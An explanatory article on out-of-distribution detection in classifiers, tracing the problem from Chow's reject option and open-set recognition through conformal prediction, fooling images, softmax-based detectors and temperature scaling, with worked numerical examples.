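# Is out-of-distribution detection a fundamental problem in machine learning?

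## Classifiers, training distributions and uncertainty

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. The task arises because an ordinary classifier, trained on labelled examples, assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the input belongs to none of them. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", sometimes with high confidence.

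The confidence comes from the last step of the computation. A neural network produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of the results. The largest probability is the softmax confidence. Logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" give "cat" a probability of about 95%. So do logits of −6 and −9, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The probabilities must add up to one across the listed classes, which leaves no share for "neither". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of the aeroplane in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*: if it happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it confidently, even though it looks like neither animal.

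### One distribution for training and use

The theory behind classifiers assumes that training examples and all later inputs are drawn independently from a single probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. This assumption is usually abbreviated as i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC) illustrate it with the example of picking a card from a deck, putting it back, reshuffling and picking again.

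Under this assumption, a finite sample supports conclusions about unseen inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) sets out the standard account. The goal is to minimise the classifier's risk, which is its expected loss under the true distribution. Nobody knows that distribution, so the learning algorithm minimises the average loss on the training sample instead, and developers estimate the risk on held-out examples. If a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 held-out photographs right, its accuracy on further draws from the same source is very probably within half a percentage point of 95%.

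That estimate holds only if the inputs met in deployment follow the distribution that supplied the training examples, as *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) explains. Without some link between the two, low training error implies nothing about accuracy in deployment. The UBC slides give the extreme case, in which an adversary takes the training data and flips every label, so a classifier that fit the original data perfectly gets everything wrong. In a milder case, one input in ten is an aeroplane, and the cat-and-dog classifier gets all of those wrong. Its real accuracy drops from 95% to 85.5%, while its accuracy on the held-out test stays at 95%.

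Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Most experiments use a narrower definition, in which OOD inputs are images or texts from a class absent in training.

### What can shift

A distribution over inputs and labels undergoes semantic shift when the classes that occur change, such as when aeroplanes first appear. It undergoes covariate shift when the inputs look different but the right label for each stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) writes covariate shift as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, with P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given an input, unchanged. Li and colleagues' examples of covariate shift are image noise, cartoon versions of natural photographs, and typed characters in place of handwritten ones.

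New categories and unfamiliar conditions are different problems, and a driving system can encounter either without the other. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives two examples: a bicycle, when the system has no category for bicycles, and night-time, when the categories are familiar but performance is likely to suffer.

The two kinds of shift also call for different responses. No label the classifier could give the aeroplane would be correct, so it should give none. A cat photographed at dusk is still a cat, and users would mostly prefer a correct label to a warning. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that tried to settle the field's vocabulary, reports that mainstream work on detection therefore targets semantic shift, while researchers use covariate shift mainly to test how well models generalise.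 The survey allows for exceptions, such as some medical settings where a model should refuse any input that departs from its training data, whether or not the class is new. To cover both cases, it gives a second definition of detection as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

The same survey compares OOD detection with three related tasks. Open-set recognition is essentially the same problem, but researchers usually benchmark it differently. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single group and does not require the model to predict a class. Outlier detection takes a complete dataset and finds the examples that differ from the rest.

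The boundary between ID and OOD is hard to draw for covariate shift. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ran a trained network on them. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. These results show no clear point where the images stop being in-distribution. The boundary is easier to draw for new classes, since a dinosaur is plainly not among the ten, but it still depends on which classes somebody chose to include.

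### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector reduces each input to one number, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. Here, a high score means "familiar", and the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold as OOD. The score can be, for example, the softmax confidence or the negative of the distance between the network's internal representation of the input and those of the training examples.

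Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define the task formally. A network is trained on images from a distribution P. At test time, each image comes from either P or a second distribution, Q, and the detector must decide which using only the image. In deployment, however, the designer does not know Q.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), one of two measures that recur throughout the literature, is the chance that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. If three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.4, the ID input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

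FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Li and colleagues tested several scores computed from logits on 14 image models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The average FPR95 was over 60%. In a batch of 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, a detector with an FPR95 of 60% would reject 50 ID images and accept 600 OOD images.

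Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, which helps in comparing methods but can mislead in practice. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a much better detector, with an FPR95 of 10%, would flag 90 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct.

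The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier makes 200 predictions. It is 90% confident in 100 of them and gets 80 right. It is 60% confident in the other 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.05.

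If we now add 50 aeroplanes and the classifier calls each of them a cat with 90% confidence, the upper bin holds 150 predictions, of which 80 are still right. Its accuracy is therefore 53% and its gap 0.37. The bin now has three fifths of the weight, so the ECE rises to 0.22, even though the classifier has not changed. A model is calibrated with respect to a particular distribution, and it can lose calibration when the distribution changes, just as it can lose accuracy. Guo and colleagues therefore assume that training, validation and test data share one distribution when they describe ways to repair calibration, such as temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single fitted number.

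Calibration and detection also depend on different properties of a score. AUROC depends only on how the score ranks inputs, while calibration depends on its values, so squaring every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged but makes calibrated confidences too low. A classifier that assigns 50% confidence to every photograph in an evenly split set of cats and dogs is perfectly calibrated but useless as a detector. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish calibration, which concerns the chance of being correct on ID data alone, from detection scores, which aim to widen the gap between ID and OOD data and may no longer be meaningful as probabilities.

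### Two kinds of uncertainty

Low confidence may have different causes, only one of which involves unfamiliarity. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from random outcomes or ambiguous inputs, and it remains however much data there is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

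When a cat-and-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane, its uncertainty seems epistemic, and many detection methods rest on that idea. But whether more data could reduce this uncertainty depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a small counterexample. Inputs are of two types, 0 and 1, and all training data are of type 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At type 1, the label equals a hidden bit, fixed in advance. A million more training examples would leave the odds for the type 1 label at fifty-fifty, because they carry no information about the bit, while a single example of type 1 would reveal it. The uncertainty is due to ignorance, so it is hardly aleatoric, yet no amount of data from the training distribution reduces it. Young concludes that reducibility depends on both the uncertainty and how the data are collected.

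The example is artificial because it separates the two types completely. Young also shows that when a small fraction of the training data is of type 1, the uncertainty does shrink, but the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. Others keep the two-way split but attach a condition. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes a defence on which "reducible" always means reducible within a stated set-up, which may permit more data, extra features or a richer family of models. The same uncertainty can then be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another. On both views, more examples of cats and dogs need not help with aeroplanes, which is what matters for detection.

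### Three questions that come apart

People often treat low softmax confidence as evidence that an input is from another distribution, that the model is unsure which label to give, and that the model's answer is wrong. These three things often occur together, but they don't have to.

A model can reasonably be uncertain about an image from its training distribution. For example, if a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, either label fits. ImageNet contains many such images. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet images that human annotators had given several valid labels with images from classes outside ImageNet. Scores based on the model's uncertainty distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The confidently labelled aeroplane is the reverse case, because the input is OOD but the model's output shows no uncertainty.

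Detecting OOD inputs is also different from detecting misclassified ones. In the brightness experiment by Guérin and colleagues, the network failed on most images at a brightness factor of four but still labeled one cat correctly. A detector that flags that image as shifted is right, but it rejects a correct label. This cannot happen with inputs from a new class, because the classifier gets all of them wrong. But even if all OOD inputs came from new classes, an ideal OOD detector would still accept the ID inputs that the classifier mislabels.

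A model can also be confident and wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two ImageNet test images that a strong network misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with 83% and 88% confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes such mistakes, because it is wrong on a tenth of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated predicting errors and detecting OOD inputs as separate but related problems, and tried the same score on both. Later work was less careful to distinguish them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) observes that the stated purpose of most OOD detection papers is to catch wrong predictions, but their experiments measure how well methods detect distribution shift.

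Guérin and colleagues propose to judge a monitor by whether it rejects the inputs on which the model errs, rather than by whether it detects out-of-distribution inputs. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. Unlike the edge of a distribution, an error is well defined wherever a true label exists. However, the set of inputs to reject changes when the model is retrained. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, first check whether the input belongs to the training distribution and, if it does, whether the label can be trusted. They use a separate score and threshold for each check.

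### What "fundamental" could mean

Whether OOD detection is a fundamental problem depends on which of three claims "fundamental" stands for. One of these claims could be true even if the others are false.

One claim is that better training on ID data cannot by itself solve OOD detection. A classifier of cats and dogs needs only the features that separate cats from dogs, so training does not push it to learn others. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. A standard detector based on distances between internal representations scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the network represented dogs much as it represented cats. They attribute this to the training objective, which does not require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, rather than to any inherent difficulty in telling the two apart.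 Scale helps somewhat, but errors remain. When they took features from a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data and trained a linear classifier on examples from both ImageNet and similar unseen classes, it still had more than 5% error in separating them. A nonlinear classifier might do better. Such pre-training also involves much more than better training on ID data, since internet images are likely to include the supposedly unseen classes.

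Out-of-distribution detection might also be fundamental to learning theory. The classical results on generalisation explain why success on a sample carries over to new draws from the same distribution. Their central notion is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A problem is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough samples, solves it to any chosen accuracy with high probability. Detection adds a second distribution that supplies no samples in training. If detection is learnable only under particular conditions, those conditions belong in an account of what learning from data can achieve. But detection might also be a familiar problem under a new name, in which case studying it would add little to the theory.

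Practitioners who call OOD detection fundamental tend to mean that no reliable classifier can do without it. Sharon Yixuan Li (2021), in *Making AI safe and reliable*, calls it a "fundamental problem" to make AI systems know what they do not know, and gives the example of a medical system that recommends the wrong treatment for a disease absent from its training data. Such a system needs a safeguard, but it is less clear that the safeguard must be an OOD detector, because the aim is to avoid acting on wrong answers and there are other ways to do that. In selective classification, the model may abstain on any input, and users judge it by its errors on the inputs it answers. Such a model could in principle be reliable without identifying which distribution an input came from. The disagreement is over whether it can learn when to abstain on diseases absent from its training data if it learns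 only from its mistakes on the diseases included there.

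## Rejecting doubtful and unfamiliar inputs, 1970 to 2014

Engineers let classifiers abstain long before deep learning. Machines that read printed text sent rejected characters to a second scan or a human inspector, whereas misread characters could pass unnoticed. Designers had to decide how many rejections to accept in exchange for fewer errors. C. K. Chow derived the best rule for when to reject in 1957 and worked out how errors and rejections trade off in a 1970 paper. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) credits the 1970 paper with the cost-based model of rejection. Selective classification grew out of the same idea, though researchers tested it on unfamiliar inputs only much later.

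### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a rejection costs c. For a given input, let m be the probability of the most likely class. A classifier that answers should name that class, and it will be wrong with probability 1 − m, so answering has an expected cost of 1 − m. Rejecting costs c. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

1 − m > c, or equivalently m < 1 − c.

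The total expected loss is an average over inputs, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input also minimises the total. With c = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.8. The classifier answers when m is 0.95, because the expected loss from answering is only 0.05, and rejects when m is 0.7, because that loss would be 0.3. With two classes, m is never below 0.5, so the classifier should never reject if the loss from a rejection is more than half the loss from an error.

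Chow gives an example with one measurement and two equally common classes. Values in class A spread evenly from 0 to 1, and values in class B spread evenly from 0.5 to 2.5. Both classes occur between 0.5 and 1, where A is twice as likely because its values are spread over a range half as wide, so m is 2/3. With c = 0.2, the classifier rejects everything in this overlap. It then makes no errors, but it rejects three eighths of all inputs. Without the option to reject, it would answer "A" throughout the overlap and be wrong on one eighth of all inputs. Rejection gives up two correct answers for each error it avoids, but it lowers the average loss per input from 0.125 to 0.075.

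Under this rule, each input the classifier accepts has a probability of at most c of being misclassified, so the expected error rate among accepted inputs is also at most c. Chow also showed that a developer can calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes as the cut-off moves, without any true labels. This was useful because somebody otherwise had to inspect the characters by hand to find the misread ones. Both results hold only if the probabilities are correct.

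### Wrong probabilities and missing classes

In practice a classifier only estimates the probabilities. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) consider a classifier that overstates the probability of one class and understates that of another where the two overlap. With a single cut-off, it accepts some inputs it should reject and rejects others it should accept, and no choice of cut-off corrects both mistakes. They propose a separate cut-off for each class. On images of English farmland with five types of land cover, this made a nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate at every rejection rate they tried, up to 20%. The comparison favours their method, because they set the cut-offs on the same test data they used to measure accuracy, which five cut-offs can fit more closely than one.

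Separate cut-offs don't help with an input from an unlisted class. Chow calculates the overall density of inputs by adding the densities of the listed classes, which assumes that there are no others. The class probabilities are undefined where that sum is zero, and Chow deletes this region before applying the rule. In the example with classes A and B, an input of 10 falls in the deleted region.

Under bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions the density is never zero, so the rule does give an answer, but it can be a bad one. Say that one measurement separates cats from dogs, that both are equally common, and that their distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and means of −1 for cats and +1 for dogs. Chow's rule then rejects measurements within a fixed distance of the midpoint:

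distance = variance ÷ gap between the means × ln(1/c − 1)

With c = 0.2, this is ½ × ln 4, or about 0.69. The classifier rejects inputs between −0.69 and 0.69 and accepts all others, however extreme. An aeroplane that measures 10 is nine standard deviations from the average dog, but it is even further from the average cat, so the formula gives "dog" a probability of more than 99.9999%.

The calculation leaves out a factor. The probability that the classifier's answer is correct is

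P(the input is from a listed class) × P(the answer is correct, given that it is).

Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to one of the listed classes. If half the inputs that look like a certain photograph came from unlisted classes, a stated probability of 0.95 would really be 0.475. At c = 0.2, the classifier should reject the photograph, because 0.475 is below the threshold of 0.8. Adding an "other" class would fix the rule in principle, but the designer would need to know how common inputs from unlisted classes are and what they look like, and the training data contain no examples of them.

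### Rejecting inputs far from the training data

Another approach is to check whether an input resembles the training data at all. In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson proposed rejecting an input if its density, summed over the listed classes, falls below a threshold. They called this distance reject and contrasted it with ambiguity reject, Chow's kind, which applies to inputs that lie between known classes. A classifier can use both. The table shows both applied to the cats and dogs, with c = 0.2 and a density threshold of 0.01.

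| Measurement | Largest class probability | Density | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | ambiguity reject |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 | accept as "dog" |
| 10 | above 0.999999 | below 10⁻¹⁷ | distance reject |

The threshold of 0.01 is arbitrary. It rejects measurements beyond about 3.4 in either direction, which include fewer than 1% of cats and dogs. Without knowing where unfamiliar inputs fall, we cannot say how many it would catch.

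Christopher Bishop brought the idea to neural networks in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Industrial users were reluctant to adopt networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified unfamiliar, or "novel", inputs as an important potential source of errors. He proposed estimating the density of the training inputs and treating a low density at a new input as a warning about the network's output. He demonstrated the method on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once.

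*A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) modelled the "normal" states of a system as a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The model grew during training, and the threshold that controlled its growth was later used to flag new inputs as novel, so fewer thresholds had to be chosen by hand. Roberts and Tarassenko used the method to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings. It needs no examples of seizures for training because it flags any departure from normal.

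A density threshold also follows from Chow's reasoning if one is willing to make an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs. Let a share π of all inputs come from unlisted classes, and let these inputs spread evenly over a wide range, with constant density u. If p(x) is the density of the training distribution at input x, the probability that x comes from a listed class is

(1 − π) p(x) ÷ [(1 − π) p(x) + π u].

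This probability depends on the input only through p(x) and increases with p(x), so it makes sense to reject inputs of low density. If a tenth of inputs are unfamiliar and spread evenly from −50 to 50, an input at 1 has a 99.5% chance of being a cat or a dog, and an input at 10 has almost none. But if the unfamiliar inputs are foxes with measurements similar to dogs', they fall where the density is high and the method accepts them. The method also requires a good estimate of p(x), which is much harder to get for photographs than for a single measurement, and density models later failed on images in unexpected ways.

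### Open-set recognition

The problem of missing classes also arose in object recognition. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) formally defined recognition when some classes appear only in testing, so that "unknown" must be a possible answer. They started from the support vector machine (SVM), which in its linear form separates two classes with the plane that leaves the widest gap between them. If one class is dogs, the SVM labels everything on that side of the plane "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training data. A linear SVM trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds may therefore label a raccoon "dog".

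Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from the training data "open space". They define open-space risk for a recogniser of a single class as the fraction of the volume it assigns to the class that is open space. Only volume within some large ball around the data counts. Suppose a recogniser labels every measurement above 0 as "dog", the ball extends from −100 to 100, and open space begins at 4. The label covers 100 units, of which 96 are open space, so the risk is 0.96. If the recogniser labels only measurements between 0 and 5 as "dog", the label covers 5 units, of which 1 is open space, and the risk drops to 0.2.

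A recogniser could keep this risk low by accepting almost nothing, so they minimise a sum:

open-space risk + λ × error on the training data

The constant λ sets the balance between the two. They justify measuring risk by volume with the principle of indifference, since far from known data there is no reason to think one label more likely than another. A density threshold rests on a similar assumption, that inputs are evenly spread.

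Scheirer and colleagues' method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the SVM's and accepts only inputs between the two. This limits the accepted region in one direction, but the region still extends without end along the planes. They describe the method as only a first step.

They trained recognisers on Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs, and took the unfamiliar test images from ImageNet. In one set-up, they trained each recogniser on 70 images of its own class and 14 from each of five others. It then had to distinguish 30 images of its class from 435 images of 87 other classes. The 1-vs-set machine did significantly better than ordinary linear SVMs in nearly every comparison. But because the unfamiliar images came from a different collection, they may have differed from the training images in style as well as subject, which would mix semantic with covariate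 shift.

A test on faces avoids this problem, since all the photographs came from one collection. The 1-vs-set machine and the ordinary SVM both learned to recognise 12 people, and they performed about equally well when the test included only those 12. The 1-vs-set machine did significantly better when the test added up to 82 strangers, so the ordinary SVM's good result on familiar faces did not predict how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

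### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not need the correct probabilities that Chow's rule requires. The user chooses an error rate ε, and the method returns a set of labels guaranteed to contain the right one with probability at least 1 − ε. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) names a 1998 paper by Gammerman and colleagues as the first work on the method.

In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) demonstrate the method on 25 iris flowers. For 24 of them, the sepal length and the species, either setosa or versicolor, are known. The task is to predict the species of the 25th, whose sepal length of 6.8 is the longest in the sample.

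1. Choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a flower fits in with the rest. Here it is the distance in sepal length to the nearest flower of the same species, divided by the distance to the nearest flower of the other species.
2. Provisionally label the new flower setosa. The nearest setosa measures 5.5 and the nearest versicolor 6.7, so the score is 1.3 ÷ 0.1 = 13.
3. Score the other 24 flowers in the same way and count how many of the 25 score at least 13. There are two, including the new flower, so the p-value for setosa is 2/25, or 0.08.
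4. Repeat with the label versicolor. The new flower now scores 0.1 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.077. Eight of the 25 flowers score at least that much, so the p-value is 0.32.
5. Return every label whose p-value is greater than ε.

With ε = 0.08, the set contains only versicolor, which is correct. With ε = 0.05, it contains both species, so it is certain to be right but does not narrow down the species. With ε = 1/3, it is empty, so it is certain to be wrong. The guarantee applies to the method's success rate over many predictions, so an individual set can be obviously right or wrong.

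The guarantee requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. *Conformal prediction* (2024) notes that this is a weaker condition than i.i.d. sampling. For instance, cards dealt from a shuffled deck without replacement are exchangeable but not independent. If the 25 flowers are exchangeable, the new flower under its true label is as likely as any other to have the highest score, the second highest, and so on. With ε = 0.08, the set leaves out the true species only when the new flower's score is among the top two, and the chance of that is at most 2/25, or 0.08. The guarantee holds for any nonconformity score, though a poor score makes the sets larger.

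The argument fails when the new flower comes from a different distribution. Setosas from a place where sepals grow longer would tend to rank near the top, and the method would leave out their true species at a rate above ε. For a flower of a third species, every possible set is wrong, because neither label is correct.

An empty set can still serve as a warning. Shafer and Vovk recommend reporting the confidence and credibility of each prediction. Confidence is the highest level 1 − ε at which the set contains a single label, here 92%. Credibility is the largest p-value of any label, here 32%. Low confidence indicates that another label is also plausible, and low credibility indicates that the input fits no label well. But credibility depends heavily on the choice of score. With two other scores, the same flower had a credibility of 8% and 100%. Exchangeability guarantees that familiar inputs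 will rarely have very low credibility, but it does not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will have very low credibility.

### Different grounds for refusing

By 2014, the literature contained two reasons for a classifier to refuse an answer. It could be unsure which of the known classes was correct, or the input could be unfamiliar. Scheirer and colleagues explicitly separated the two, pointing out that the usual reject option expresses doubt about samples whose class probabilities are close to chance and is not meant to reject samples from outside the known classes.

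Rules for rejecting doubtful inputs are easier to test than rules for rejecting unfamiliar ones. With labelled examples of cats and dogs, a developer can measure how often a classifier errs at each level of doubt and set Chow's cut-off accordingly. The developer can use the same examples to estimate how many familiar inputs a density threshold would reject, but not how many unfamiliar inputs it would catch. To estimate that, the methods of this period had to assume where unfamiliar inputs would fall, usually far from the training data or evenly across the whole space.

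## Overconfident networks and the first detectors, 2015 to 2017

By 2014, deep neural networks recognised objects in photographs nearly as well as people did. But like the linear SVM, they assigned every possible image to one of the listed classes, even images far from any training example. Over the next three years, researchers found how confident networks could be on such images, and used that confidence to build the first detectors.

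### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a trained network would classify with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly alters an image, runs the network on the result, and keeps the new version if the network's confidence in some class is higher than the best so far for that class. They had hoped that this would produce recognisable pictures, although the algorithm selected images only by confidence.

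They ran the search against two networks. LeNet, a small network, classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set and gets fewer than 1% wrong. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the version they used misclassifies 42.6% of them. They built images in two ways. In the first, every pixel varied independently, which produced images like television static. In the second, an evolved formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

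Within 50 generations, LeNet had classified a static image as each digit with 99.99% confidence, and patterns took about as many generations. None of the images looked like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 22%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. With patterns, its median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as its confidence on natural photographs.

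Many of the patterns contained some feature of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that the networks respond to whatever distinguishes a class from the others, and that the region of inputs a network assigns to a class is much larger than the part its training examples occupy. They add that a model that also estimated the density of inputs could discount confident answers in empty regions, but that no such model then worked at the scale of ImageNet.

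Simpler defences had mixed results. Retraining LeNet with an eleventh class for fooling images did not help, because even after 15 rounds the search still found new ones that LeNet classified with 99.99% confidence. The same retraining cut AlexNet's median confidence in fooling images from 88% to 12%, possibly because the patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Averaging the outputs of three different networks still left 231 of the 1,000 classes with a fooling image classified at 90% confidence or more.

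Psychologists later disagreed over how recognisable these images are to people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often pick the machine's label from a few alternatives, even for images that earlier work had described as totally unrecognisable. A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and found that agreement fell to near chance with better controls.

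Fooling images come from a deliberate search, so they show that networks can be confident about meaningless images, but not how often a deployed system would meet such images. A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) at least shows that the problem is not limited to two networks. It covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that moves away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a last region and stays there, and each logit then changes linearly. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit in almost every direction, so the confidence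 approaches 100%.

Suppose the "cat" logit rises by 2 per unit of distance and the "dog" logit by 1. The confidence in "cat" is 73% at distance 1, 99.3% at distance 5 and above 99.99% at distance 10. If the logits are divided by a fixed number greater than 1, confidence still reaches these levels, but at greater distances. The Gaussian example with cats and dogs behaved the same way under Chow's rule, so the problem is not unique to neural networks.

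Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can move only so far. The theorem also does not cover every classifier. They prove that radial basis function networks, which compute their scores from distances to the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) obtains a similar guarantee for ReLU networks by adding an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data.

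### Softmax confidence as a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel showed in 2016 that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs better than these results would suggest. Their method uses the confidence as the detection score, so it requires no retraining or extra model. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with an easy way to test detectors, which was to train on one public data set and use another as the unfamiliar inputs.

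They tried the score on images, text and speech. For images, they used a small three-layer network on MNIST and 40-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. The table gives some of the results. The first three rows show how well the score separates correct answers from errors, and the other rows show how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The last column gives the average confidence on the errors or the unfamiliar inputs.

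| Training data | Inputs to detect | AUROC | Average confidence on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | misread digits | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | misclassified images | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | misclassified images | 87% | 66% |
| MNIST | random Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST | letters in various typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
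| 15 newsgroups | posts from 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | blog posts | 61% | 93% |

The digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which makes no sense as a probability. But it was usually even more confident about real digits, so its scores could still help separate digits from noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence but useful for comparing inputs. A threshold chosen for one network may therefore be useless for another.

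The scores were lowest where the unfamiliar inputs most resembled the training data. The AUROC was only 75% for posts from the five omitted newsgroups, which are the same kind of text as the training posts but on other subjects. The blog result is harder to interpret because the task was to label each word's part of speech, and the same labels apply to blogs. This is covariate shift, and a tagger that stays confident may be labeling the words correctly.

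### Miscalibration and temperature scaling

In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested whether networks' confidence matched their accuracy on familiar inputs. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer LeNet had an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.049. A 110-layer residual network (ResNet-110) was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165, nearly all of it from overconfidence. Image and text classifiers of several other designs typically had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

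They trace the problem to the training loss, the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once a network classifies almost all training examples correctly, it can still reduce this loss by becoming more confident. With two classes and a gap of 3 between the logits, a correct answer has a probability of 95% and a loss of 0.05. Doubling the gap to 6 cuts the loss to 0.002. But on a new example that the network gets wrong, the same doubling raises the loss from about 3 to 6. Large networks have enough capacity to keep lowering the training loss this way for a long time. In one training run of a ResNet-110, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, because the network's probabilities got worse.

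Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated in their experiments. So were networks trained with batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, or with a weaker penalty on large weights. They do not claim that any of these factors causes poor calibration.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Developers choose T after training by minimising the negative log-likelihood on held-out labelled examples. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 3 on every input, so its confidence is always 95%, but it is right on only 80% of held-out examples. A confidence of 80% corresponds to a gap of ln 4, or 1.39, so the fitted temperature is 3 ÷ 1.39, or about 2.2.

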